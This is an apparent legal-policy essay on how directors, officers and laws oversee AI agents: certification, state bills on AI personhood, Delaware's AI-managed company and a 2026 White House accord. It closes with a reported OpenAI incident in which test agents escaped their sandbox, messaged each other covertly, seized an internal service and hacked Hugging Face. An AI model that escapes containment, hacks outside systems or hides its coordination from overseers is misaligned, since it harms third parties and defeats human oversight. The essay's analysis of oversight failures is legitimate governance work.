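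It makes more sense for an executive to certify facts she can find out. The invented developer's agents gave themselves forbidden access in six of 400 test runs. An executive there could certify that the tests used the same model the company was about to launch, that she had read the reports on all six failures, and that the company had closed the route the agents used. She could not honestly certify that this would never happen again, but she could list what remained uncertain. An investigator could check each statement she made and might find it false.

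Much of the evidence may itself come from AI systems. If agents run the tests and summarise the results, the executive's signature provides little assurance unless people have checked a sample of the underlying records. SB 1047 would have revealed whether they had, because it required the officer to describe how she verified compliance rather than just sign.

Another danger is that signing becomes routine. Users of Anthropic's programming agent approve nearly all of its permission requests, and an executive who signs the same form every quarter may become just as inattentive. It would probably be better to require a signature before an important change, such as the first time a company lets a model work overnight without supervision. This would also correct the timing in SB 1047, under which the officer could sign a month after launch.

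The research on Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that companies may also move risks to places the certificate does not cover. Lifland and colleagues point out a gap of this kind in SB 27. Its limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, so a company could do its AI research with smaller models that are nearly as good. The company's chief technology officer could then truthfully certify that it obeyed the cap, even though the research continued at almost the same speed.

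Even so, SB 27's monthly reports would be a good place to try certification. Like revenue, the share of computing power that goes to research is a number an executive can trace to records. But the bill lets each developer choose how to measure that share, which leaves some room to make it look smaller. Independent verification of the reports would not begin until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap takes effect. Lawmakers could require the chief technology officer to sign each report issued during those months and explain any change in how the share is measured.

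## Bills that bar AI systems from serving as directors or officers

Laws that require executives to sign reports or pay fines were written on the assumption that executives are human. A few companies have given AI systems a seat at board meetings, and lawmakers in Ohio and Missouri have tried to forbid this. Delaware officials, by contrast, are considering a new kind of company managed by an AI agent. California stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm on its own, but has not restricted the job titles an AI system can hold.

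### Directors, officers and experts in Delaware

AI systems already cannot sit on the board of a Delaware corporation. Section 141 of the Delaware Code requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being, and requires the business to be managed "by or under the direction of" the board. A corporation's charter can give the board's powers to someone else, but the section refers to whoever receives them as a "person or persons".

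Section 142, on officers, is looser. It lets the bylaws or the board decide which officers a company has and how to choose them, and it does not require officers to be human. A court might still refuse to accept an AI system as an officer, with good reason. Since the McDonald's ruling, officers have had to pass credible warnings to the board. If an AI system were head of compliance and failed to pass one on, shareholders would gain nothing by suing it, because it has no money or career to lose. They would have to sue the directors who appointed it and prove that those directors acted in bad faith.

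Directors are more likely to use AI as a source of advice. Section 141(e), which protects directors who rely in good faith on experts, describes an expert as "any other person". An article on the legal website Mondaq argues that an AI system does not fit this description because it cannot exercise professional judgement or assume legal responsibility. To be protected, a board therefore has to rely on the people who use and check the system.

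This may make little difference to directors. Suppose a board is considering buying a rival company. If the head of finance has an AI system value the rival, checks the figures and presents them as her own, the directors are relying on an officer's report, which the section covers. If the directors ask the system for a valuation themselves, they probably lose that protection but keep that of the business judgment rule, so shareholders would still have to show something like gross negligence.

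The difficult case is an officer who forwards the system's answer unchecked. Directors need not investigate an expert's report, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018), but the leading case, *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, allows them only "good faith, not blind reliance". Directors would probably be safe if they honestly believed that the head of finance had checked the system's valuation, but they would risk liability if they knew she had not.

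### AI systems at board meetings

Most of the AI systems that companies have announced as board members have no decision-making power. In 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, appointed Aiden Insight as a non-voting board observer. Its tasks include analysing data, assessing risks and monitoring compliance. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026), a survey for the International Bar Association, also describes an AI adviser to the board of an Australian property institute and a pilot at Lloyds, the British bank.

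In August 2022 NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese video game company, announced that Tang Yu, which it called an AI-powered virtual humanoid robot, would be the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. NetDragon presented Tang Yu largely as a tool for analysing data and supporting daily decisions, and the parent company kept its human directors and chief executive.

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong fund, introduced an AI system called Vital to assess biotech companies against more than 50 risk parameters. Bana and Julka report that Vital gained a vote on investments. In 2025 Kazakhstan appointed an AI system as an independent voting member of the board of Samruk-Kazyna, its sovereign wealth fund.

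Bana and Julka argue that human directors keep their duties of care and loyalty, however much an AI system shapes their decisions. That is the usual legal position, but it is hard to apply when a system on the board breaks a tie. Suppose the human directors of a fund split evenly over a $2 billion purchase and the system casts the deciding vote. The directors who voted against the purchase can hardly be held responsible for it, those who voted for it may have acted in good faith, and nobody can sue the system.

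The best argument for AI in the boardroom is that it could make outside directors less dependent on executives by searching years of board papers for inconsistencies or comparing managers' claims with outside data. An AI system does not need a vote to do this. A board that oversees self-directing agents could use such a system as a second source of information, provided those agents did not produce all the data.

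Directors might also trust an AI system too much. Bana and Julka cite a study by the software company SAP in which about 74% of executives trusted business advice from AI more than advice from colleagues or friends. SAP sells AI products, so the figure may be too high, but it suggests that blind reliance is a real danger.

### What the Ohio and Missouri bills would do

Thad Claggett, the Republican chair of the Ohio House's technology committee, introduced House Bill 469 in 2025 to keep humans in control of machines, according to Fox News. Missouri lawmakers proposed several versions of a similar bill, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act. The table compares the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* with the Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012*, which a committee approved in February 2026.

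| Subject | Ohio HB 469 | Missouri SB 1012, committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | AI systems are non-sentient and cannot be legal persons | The same |
| Company posts | No AI system may be an officer, director or manager; any appointment is void | The same, and no AI system may have the final say on matters that require fiduciary judgement |
| Property | AI systems cannot own anything; their assets belong to whoever is responsible for them | The same |
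| Harm | The owner or user who directed or employed the system is responsible; developers may be liable for defects | The same, and nobody can escape liability by blaming only the system's autonomous behaviour |
| Supervision | Owners must maintain proper oversight and control | Owners and operators must maintain and document reasonable oversight |
| Parent companies | Liable only if the plaintiff proves one of three abuses | A court may hold them liable for the same three abuses |

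A company could easily comply with Ohio's ban on AI officers by appointing a human chief executive who carries out whatever plan an AI agent produces. The ban would at least ensure that there was a person to question, dismiss or sue, though she might not understand what she approved.

Missouri's committee version dealt with this by creating reserved decisions, which only a person may take. They included corporate governance, material transactions, financial reporting and "regulatory compliance determinations", which is a very broad category. In the earlier example, a drug wholesaler's agents judge whether pharmacies' orders are suspicious. Each judgement is arguably a compliance determination, so an employee would have to make the final decision every time. The research on permission requests suggests that the employee would soon be approving nearly all of the agents' judgements. It would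 be more useful to reserve the rule that defines a suspicious order, and any change to it, for a named person.

Both texts define an "owner" of an AI system as any person or company that creates, controls, deploys, operates or otherwise exercises authority over it. The literal wording could include an executive. A head of operations who sets an agent's spending limits exercises authority over it. If she also directed its work, someone it harmed might sue her personally. The definition is not limited to companies, although the drafters may have meant only her employer.

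It is also unclear whether an owner must be at fault to be liable. One clause makes the owner or user responsible for "any direct or indirect harm". Another provides that poor supervision "may constitute negligence", which would add little if owners were liable anyway. Courts would have to choose between strict liability, which does not depend on fault, and a duty to take reasonable care.

The last row of the table concerns piercing the corporate veil, which means making a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. A parent does not normally owe those debts, so a company could put a risky AI agent in a subsidiary with $50,000 in the bank and let the subsidiary go bankrupt if something went wrong. Under both texts, a court could make the parent pay if it had deliberately underfunded the subsidiary, used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability, or directly controlled decisions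 about the AI system while using layers of companies to shield itself.

The third ground could discourage good oversight. If a parent company's board closely supervises its subsidiary's agents, that supervision is half of what a plaintiff needs to prove. The plaintiff would still have to show an attempt to avoid liability, but cautious lawyers might advise the board to supervise less closely.

### How far the bills got

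Neither bill is law. Ohio's had three committee hearings in October and November 2025. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists witnesses on both sides. The bill has not left committee and will lapse when the two-year session ends at the end of the year.

Missouri's Senate passed an amended version of the bill on 6 May 2026. On 12 May, a House committee heard the bill and voted "Do Not Pass", according to FastDemocracy's *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence*. A House version had received a unanimous committee vote in March but went no further. Ungovr attributes the failure of Missouri's broader AI bills partly to pressure from the Trump administration to leave AI regulation to the federal government, and partly to fears of losing nearly $900 million in federal rural broadband funding.

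Industry groups also opposed the Missouri bill. In its testimony, *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2026), the technology trade association NetChoice focused on a clause in the Senate's final version that classed AI systems as products. Product liability law developed for physical goods that fail in predictable ways, whereas an AI system may behave in ways nobody programmed. NetChoice argued that companies would face unlimited liability for harms they could not foresee or control.

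The objection is reasonable for a small company that adjusts another developer's model and cannot test it thoroughly. It is less persuasive for a company that chooses to let an agent act without approval, because unpredictable behaviour is a known risk of that choice. The person harmed usually bears the loss if the company does not pay for the damage.

NetChoice also complained that companies would get no credit for investing in safety, because the bill barred them from using claims of ethical training as a defence. Under the committee's more limited version, a company could not escape liability merely by labelling its system "aligned" or "ethically trained", and it was expected to produce documented tests and risk controls. An executive who had paid for such tests could have shown them to a court.

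### The defence that California removed

In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It bars any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

The argument would have relied on the old principle that a careless person can sometimes escape liability if an independent event broke the link between the carelessness and the injury. A company might have claimed that its agent's own decision was such an event.

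*Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the California State Assembly's analysis of AB 316, gives the example of a company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars without properly testing how it handles road closures. At an unmarked closure, a car speeds up instead of stopping and severely injures a pedestrian. Under AB 316, the company cannot blame the software's "decision" to accelerate. It can still argue that the carmaker was partly at fault for leaving out a manual override, and a court could reduce the damages the company owes accordingly.

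Lawmakers acted before the defence had become a serious problem. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had succeeded by blaming an AI system. Its main example was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02.

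TechNet, an industry group, feared that AB 316 would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability and the fault of others. The Senate then added a clause that expressly preserves other defences, including those based on evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. The Children's Advocacy Institute (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that the amendments had removed the opposition, and the Assembly passed the bill 78 to 0 in its final vote.

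This compromise leaves courts with a difficult line to draw. A company cannot argue that its agent acted on its own, but it may be allowed to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. If a manufacturer's purchasing agent forges a bid from a supplier's rival to push down the supplier's price, and the supplier sues, the manufacturer cannot argue in its defense that the agent chose to do this. It can argue that it tested the agent, forbade deception and had no reason to expect forgery.

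The supplier has a good reply, because negligence law generally requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened, and deception by AI agents is a well-known risk. If courts accept this, the foreseeability defence will weaken as companies and researchers report more incidents. A company that records its agents' near misses would also create evidence that it could have foreseen the harm, though ignoring near misses would be worse.

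AB 316 mainly affects claims against companies, including a lawsuit connected with the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and matters less for directors. It removes a defence but does not create a new claim, so a plaintiff who sues an individual must prove that person's own fault. A director in a Delaware oversight case can still argue that she did not know about the problem and tried in good faith to supervise, because that defence does not depend on blaming the agent.

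### A company with an AI manager

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue for giving AI systems a limited legal status. John Nay runs the AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. In a 2023 essay in *Science*, Nay and a co-author argued that several states' laws do not clearly bar a business run entirely by an AI agent. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez think a ban would fail and drive such businesses offshore. They argue that if an AI-run company has a legal identity, people know whom to sue and the company has money to pay them.

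The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create a type of company called an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with an AI agent as its manager and a single owner, called the member. At first, AICs could operate only in a supervised test lasting up to two years and deal only with organisations, not individuals. The member would have to be able to shut the agent down. Before doing business, an AIC would have to disclose that the test is temporary and that the state does not endorse it.

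Humans would still be part of this arrangement. During the test, the member must itself be a Delaware business entity. If the member is a corporation, its human directors still owe it a duty of oversight.

The draft would presume that an AIC knows any fact its agent holds or can derive from its training and abilities. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily careful person would foresee. A modern model can derive a vast number of facts, so courts might need to narrow the first presumption. The basic rule is still sensible, because a company would gain nothing by leaving its logs unread. Under the federal FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the deadline for reporting an incident might not start until an employee reads the agent's log.

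The member would not have to pay the AIC's debts unless it failed to give the AIC enough capital or used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The draft defines "wilful" to include cases where a person "should have known" that the law prohibited the conduct. If courts apply that definition to the exception, the member could lose its protection through something close to carelessness, a lower threshold than the bad faith that shareholders must prove against a director.

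The remaining risk can fall on an injured person who had no dealings with the AIC. Suppose an AIC with assets of $1.5 million sells faulty brake parts to a haulage firm, and one of the firm's lorries injures a pedestrian, who wins $6 million from the AIC. If the member kept the AIC properly funded and did nothing wrong, the pedestrian can collect at most $1.5 million from the AIC and must seek the rest from anyone else who is liable, if anyone is. Unlike the haulage firm, the pedestrian did not know that an experimental company was involved.

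Michael Duffy, a legal scholar whom the California Senate Rules Committee quotes, warned of this kind of result in 2023, arguing that legal personhood for AI systems could let the people and companies that profit from them avoid liability for the harm. His objection is strong, but it also applies to companies run by humans. An ordinary subsidiary can already use agents and limit its parent's losses, and Ohio's bill would leave that protection in place unless a plaintiff proved one of the three abuses. The draft's minimum capital requirement might even leave the pedestrian better off than an ordinary subsidiary would, depending largely on the amount the Secretary of State sets.

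The argument that the new form is needed is weaker. When an agent makes a deal, the company that used it is in most cases the clear party to hold accountable, and in California that company can no longer blame the agent's autonomy. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the proposal, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that there is no clear party to hold accountable when agents make deals, but a separate legal identity would fill a gap only where no identifiable person or company is behind the agent.

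Critics also question how Delaware would run the test. A committee chaired by the Secretary of State would admit companies and could exempt them from state rules, and nobody could appeal its decisions. Many of the records companies submit would be exempt from public disclosure, which *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) identifies as a problem for accountability. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the official who would run the programme promoted it with the founder of the firm building it. The state would also earn fees from any new type of company.

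On 26 October James Comer, chair of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Nobody had introduced the bill by late November, and legislators expect to consider it in 2027. If Delaware passed it and another state adopted Ohio's approach, an agent could lawfully manage a Delaware company while the agent's appointment was void in the other state. Neither text specifies whether a supplier in that state could still enforce a contract the agent had signed.

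## The 2026 White House accord and its board committees

In a voluntary agreement with President Donald Trump, six AI companies have promised that an independent committee of each company's board will receive reports on how well the company controls its models and will make sure that it fixes any problems. No federal law in the United States gives the directors of an AI company a specific role in controlling its models.

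### What the companies signed

Six executives signed the agreement with Trump on 29 September 2026: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the EU's code of practice, did not sign this agreement.

The accord is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The accord therefore covers companies' current models, not just future systems far more capable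 than people.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four commitments. Each company will run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. An internal team will check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will independently check them too. An independent board committee will oversee this work, receive reports from the control teams and the internal and outside auditors, and ensure that the company deals with their findings.

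The EU's code of practice divides the work similarly, but it also makes individual executives, such as the head of research, responsible for particular risks. The accord assigns tasks to teams, auditors and directors, but it doesn't make any executive responsible for a risk.

The six executives signed in person and stated only what their companies would do, whereas officers who certify accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act vouch for facts.

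### Deadlines and missing definitions

The September text had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed to several with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and hold a meeting of its board committee. The companies also promised cybersecurity and biosecurity roadmaps by the end of December, according to *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026).

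The softest wording concerns the directors. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed" to having minimum standards but only "will aim" to have the committee meet and review compliance. At its first meeting, a committee may have little to review except plans. The standards are due the same day, and an auditor hired on 31 December is unlikely to have finished anything by then, a month later. The auditor also has no deadline for finishing.

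The December list also includes SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in place of xAI. The committee will presumably belong to SpaceX's board, which also oversees its rocket and satellite businesses.

Several important terms are undefined. The September text gave examples of areas to monitor, but the December statement refers to "critical areas", which Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out nobody has defined. It is unclear whether these areas cover an agent that deceives its operators or copies itself to a rented server. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so there could be six different sets, although the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to work on common ones.

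The promise about hacking also changed slightly. In September the companies promised to stop models from accessing systems in "unintended" ways, but in December the word was "unexpected". The new wording might not cover a break-in that nobody intended but that an engineer might expect after the summer's break-ins.

### The path of one bad finding

Suppose one of the six companies is testing an agent before release. The agent finds a supplier's password in an old file, logs in to the supplier's server and copies data it needs for its task. A monitoring program flags the login, and an engineer confirms what happened.

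The internal team must determine whether the controls worked. In a sense they did, because the monitoring detected the login. The team could blame the test environment, delete the password and close the case. The accord does not specify which findings the team must report to anyone else, so this one could go unreported.

The outside auditor also assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". That is a narrower question than whether the model is safe to release, and an auditor could rate the monitoring well without considering why the agent used a stolen password. The auditor may never see the case. If the company has closed 3,000 cases and the auditor reads 50 at random, the chance of reading this one is one in 60.

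The finding has a better chance of reaching the committee because the committee is meant to hear from both the people who run the controls and the auditors. If a manager leaves the login out of one report, another may still mention it. These separate reports are the strongest part of the accord's design, but they may contain only totals, such as "41 access incidents, all resolved". A director would then have to ask what the 41 incidents were.

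Suppose a director asks, and the committee learns that the supplier does not know about the break-in. The committee must ensure that the company fixes the problem, but the accord leaves open whether a fix includes telling the supplier. The accord also does not require the committee to inform the full board. Even if the committee does so, the directors can keep the matter private, since none of the four commitments requires reporting an incident to anyone outside the company.

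The finding could also become known in other ways. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force told the companies in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Faisal reports that the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The finding might reach Washington that way, though not necessarily the public or the supplier. California's SB 53 would probably not require a report either, because nobody was hurt. The supplier might notice the login in its own records. If it did not, the break-in could remain secret without anyone breaking the accord.

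### How the committee compares with an audit committee

The audit committee of an American listed company is also made up of part-time directors who depend on other people's reports. Since 2002, however, federal law has given audit committees far more authority and resources.

| Subject | Audit committee of a listed company | Committee under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Members may not be affiliated with the company or take fees from it, except for serving as directors | "Independent", with no definition |
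| Outside auditor | The committee appoints, pays and oversees the auditor | The company hires the auditor; the committee receives the reports |
| Advisers | The committee can hire its own, and the company must pay | No provision |
| Employees' complaints | The committee must provide a confidential, anonymous channel for concerns about the accounts | No provision |
| Warnings to outsiders | The auditor must sometimes go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | No provision |
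| If the company does not comply | The stock exchange can delist its shares | No penalty |

The power to appoint the auditor may matter most. If the head of research chooses the auditor and decides whether to renew the contract, the auditor has a reason not to embarrass her. A board could give its AI committee this power immediately. It could also let only the committee decide whether to launch a new agent. Without some such power, the committee can ask executives to fix a problem but can hardly "ensure" that they do.

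The duty to warn the SEC would help in the case of the stolen password. If an accountant finds an illegal act that materially affects the accounts, and the executives do not deal with it properly, the accountant may have to report it to the board. The company then has one business day to tell the SEC, and if it does not, the accountant must. An AI auditor with a similar duty would have to report a serious break-in if the board stayed silent, although lawmakers would have to decide which break-ins were serious enough.

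The rules on independence have limits even for audit committees. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so in practice every director keeps the seat with his consent, but most can still qualify as independent. A company could give the new job to its existing audit committee, which already follows the stricter rules, but people chosen for their accounting knowledge may not know what to ask about an AI agent. OpenAI already has a separate safety committee.

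Liability differs less than these powers do. Delaware's bad faith standard protects directors on both kinds of committee. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, so Texas law sets its directors' duties. Directors of a listed company sign its annual report, and investors can sue those who knew it was false, but members of the accord's committee do not have to sign anything.

Directors would face little risk in Delaware just for letting the accord lapse, because breaking a voluntary promise is not illegal. Entering someone else's computer without permission can be illegal, so a committee member who reads a clear account of the agent's login has seen something much closer to a red flag than a missed deadline. As in the Boeing case, the vaguer report, with its 41 resolved incidents, would protect the directors better.

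### Welcome and criticism

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord with reservations. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes it as a path toward self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Zuckerberg also presented it as a beginning, and according to the accord's text, turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense.

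Trump argued for self-policing on the grounds that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. That is a fair point about government inspectors, but it applies equally to the outside auditors the accord relies on. If an auditor can learn enough to judge a company's controls, a regulator could probably hire people who can too.

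Critics focus on the accord's lack of penalties or an enforcer. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

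The December meeting weakens this criticism a little. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. On 1 January a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company with no answer will look bad beside rivals that have one. That pressure works best for things outsiders can see, and they can't tell whether the auditor got access to the right models or how long the committee spent on the reports.

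### Could the promise count in court?

Breaking the accord is not itself illegal, but a company's public promises could still help someone who sues it under existing laws.

Investors would have to show that the company misled them about something important, either knowingly or recklessly. A broken promise is rarely enough, because it was misleading only if the company never meant to keep it. Judges also tend to dismiss phrases like "robust internal controls" as too vague. Claims about what a company has done or is doing are riskier. If it announces in February that an independent auditor is assessing its controls, but the auditor is still waiting for access to the models, investors can try to prove that the statement was false.

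Keeping quiet about a bad finding is usually not fraud unless the silence makes the company's other statements misleading. In 2018 Google's staff found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. According to shareholders, an internal memo warned executives that disclosure would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the shareholders sue over those reports, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A company that learned of its agent's break-in and then told investors that nothing had changed could face a similar claim.

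Anthropic has an additional reason to be careful because it sold shares to the public in November. Duball reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said its models' autonomous capabilities could increase the potential for harm. Investors who sue over a prospectus do not have to prove that the company knew a statement was false, and directors can escape liability only by showing they took reasonable care. Any description of a board committee in a prospectus would therefore need to be accurate.

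The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also act, since it can sue companies that deceive consumers and has often treated broken privacy promises as deception. Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Five days later, he chose its chairman as one of the heads of the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The chairman will know what the companies promised, but suing them would put him at odds with an administration that has chosen to let them police themselves.

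California's SB 53 already prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It also penalises large developers that do not follow their own published safety frameworks. If a large developer includes the accord's board committee in its framework, California can fine the company for failing to keep that commitment.

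The supplier in the earlier example could also use the accord in a negligence suit, where a court might let the jury consider the industry's own standards when deciding what a careful developer would have done. Six leading companies had promised to stop their models from hacking into systems, so any of them would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a break-in. The company could reply that the standards were voluntary and that it had until the end of January to put them in place.

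Nearly all of these claims would be against the company. An executive is most exposed if he personally makes a statement he knows is false, and signing the accord was not such a statement unless he never intended to keep it. A chief executive would be at much greater risk if he read minutes showing that the committee had not reviewed every incident, then assured investors in the spring of 2027 that it had.

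## OpenAI's board and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI, one of the six companies that signed the White House accord, already had a board committee on safety with more authority than the accord requires. Even so, in July 2026 its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI has published a detailed account of what its employees noticed beforehand, which makes it possible to compare the committee's powers with what happened.

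### Two boards with mostly the same people

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, whose board also controlled the business it later set up. On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest outside investor, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The board had clear legal authority to dismiss him, but the business depended on employees and investors who wanted him to stay.

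In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed, on several conditions, not to oppose the change. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. When those directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the Foundation's mission, not profits.

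The agreement also set out the powers of the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board. The committee oversees how the company develops and deploys its models. It can demand extra safeguards and halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and the Foundation had a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on its own board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once led a research team at OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, an audit of the agreement by campaigners, points out that all of the Foundation's eleven directors except Christiano and the computer scientist Zico Kolter still sit on both boards.

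The campaigners call this a structural conflict of interest, because the same people must protect the mission in one role and face pressure to raise the company's value in the other. They also list outside interests. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs one of OpenAI's business partners, and Altman and another director own shares in a chip company with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. The audit is hostile throughout, but its count of directors is easy to check. One advantage of the overlap is that directors who learn of a danger can act on both boards at once.

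### The break-in

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company was measuring how well its models could hack. It runs such tests with some safeguards switched off, to see the most a model can do, and relies on an isolated test environment to contain the agents. The agents got out, reached the internet and searched Hugging Face for the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, saw some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

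No person told the models to do this. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, also took part. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was not affected.

Some agents noted in their reasoning that they were attacking an outside company and that this was probably unauthorised. A few refused to join in. OpenAI already had programs that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

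### Who knew what

The first entry in this table comes from a New York Times investigation, and the rest from OpenAI's own publications.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who is known to have known |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the break-in | Two employees warn by email that OpenAI does not properly monitor its newest models during tests | Top executives |
| Late May | Agents in training leave messages for one another and reach the internet, both without permission | An internal team that saw signs of both |
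| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents taking a hacking test | On-call responders, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that an intruder has taken control of an internal service | The leaders in charge of incident response |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | OpenAI does not name the person who approved this |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its account |
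| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it, and OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected | OpenAI staff, who do not yet connect the attack with their agents |
| 19–21 July | Another alert leads investigators to the agents and then to Hugging Face | The security team, executives and the Safety and Security Committee |

The New York Times saw the two employees' emails. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company then added no security measures. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026) adds that, according to employees, many everyday security decisions fell to Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information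 security officer, and Altman was not deeply involved.

The complaint is harder to dismiss than most because it was about poor monitoring of models during tests, and OpenAI now admits that its best monitoring was not running on the tests that went wrong. Still, a large company receives many complaints, and after a disaster it is easy to find one that looks prophetic. The published extracts contain no prediction that agents would attack another company. OpenAI has not released the emails, so it is hard to judge how specific they were.

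OpenAI had its clearest chance to stop the test after the alert of 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found that the agents were using an internal service to pass messages and move around the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test could continue. OpenAI does not explain why, but the staff may have thought odd behaviour was normal in a hacking test. The agents had gained administrator-level control of the service on 26 June, but OpenAI describes responders finding evidence of this only on 5 July.

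By then more senior people were involved. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' access and repaired the weaknesses they knew about. But OpenAI reports that the leaders in charge did not know about the improvised message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. One team had seen an agent using the board in late May, and the on-call responders had identified it eight days before. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

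OpenAI therefore noticed trouble at least three times before the break-in, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests seems to have connected the observations. In a case like this, it matters whether a court will consider several small warnings together. The judges in the Boeing and Regions Bank cases differed on that point.

There may have been a fourth sign. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May. OpenAI confirms in its technical report that agents used several exposed accounts on 26 May, but it has found no evidence connecting this with the July attack. It is not public whether the team that saw unauthorised internet access that month also saw where the agents went.

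### OpenAI's answer

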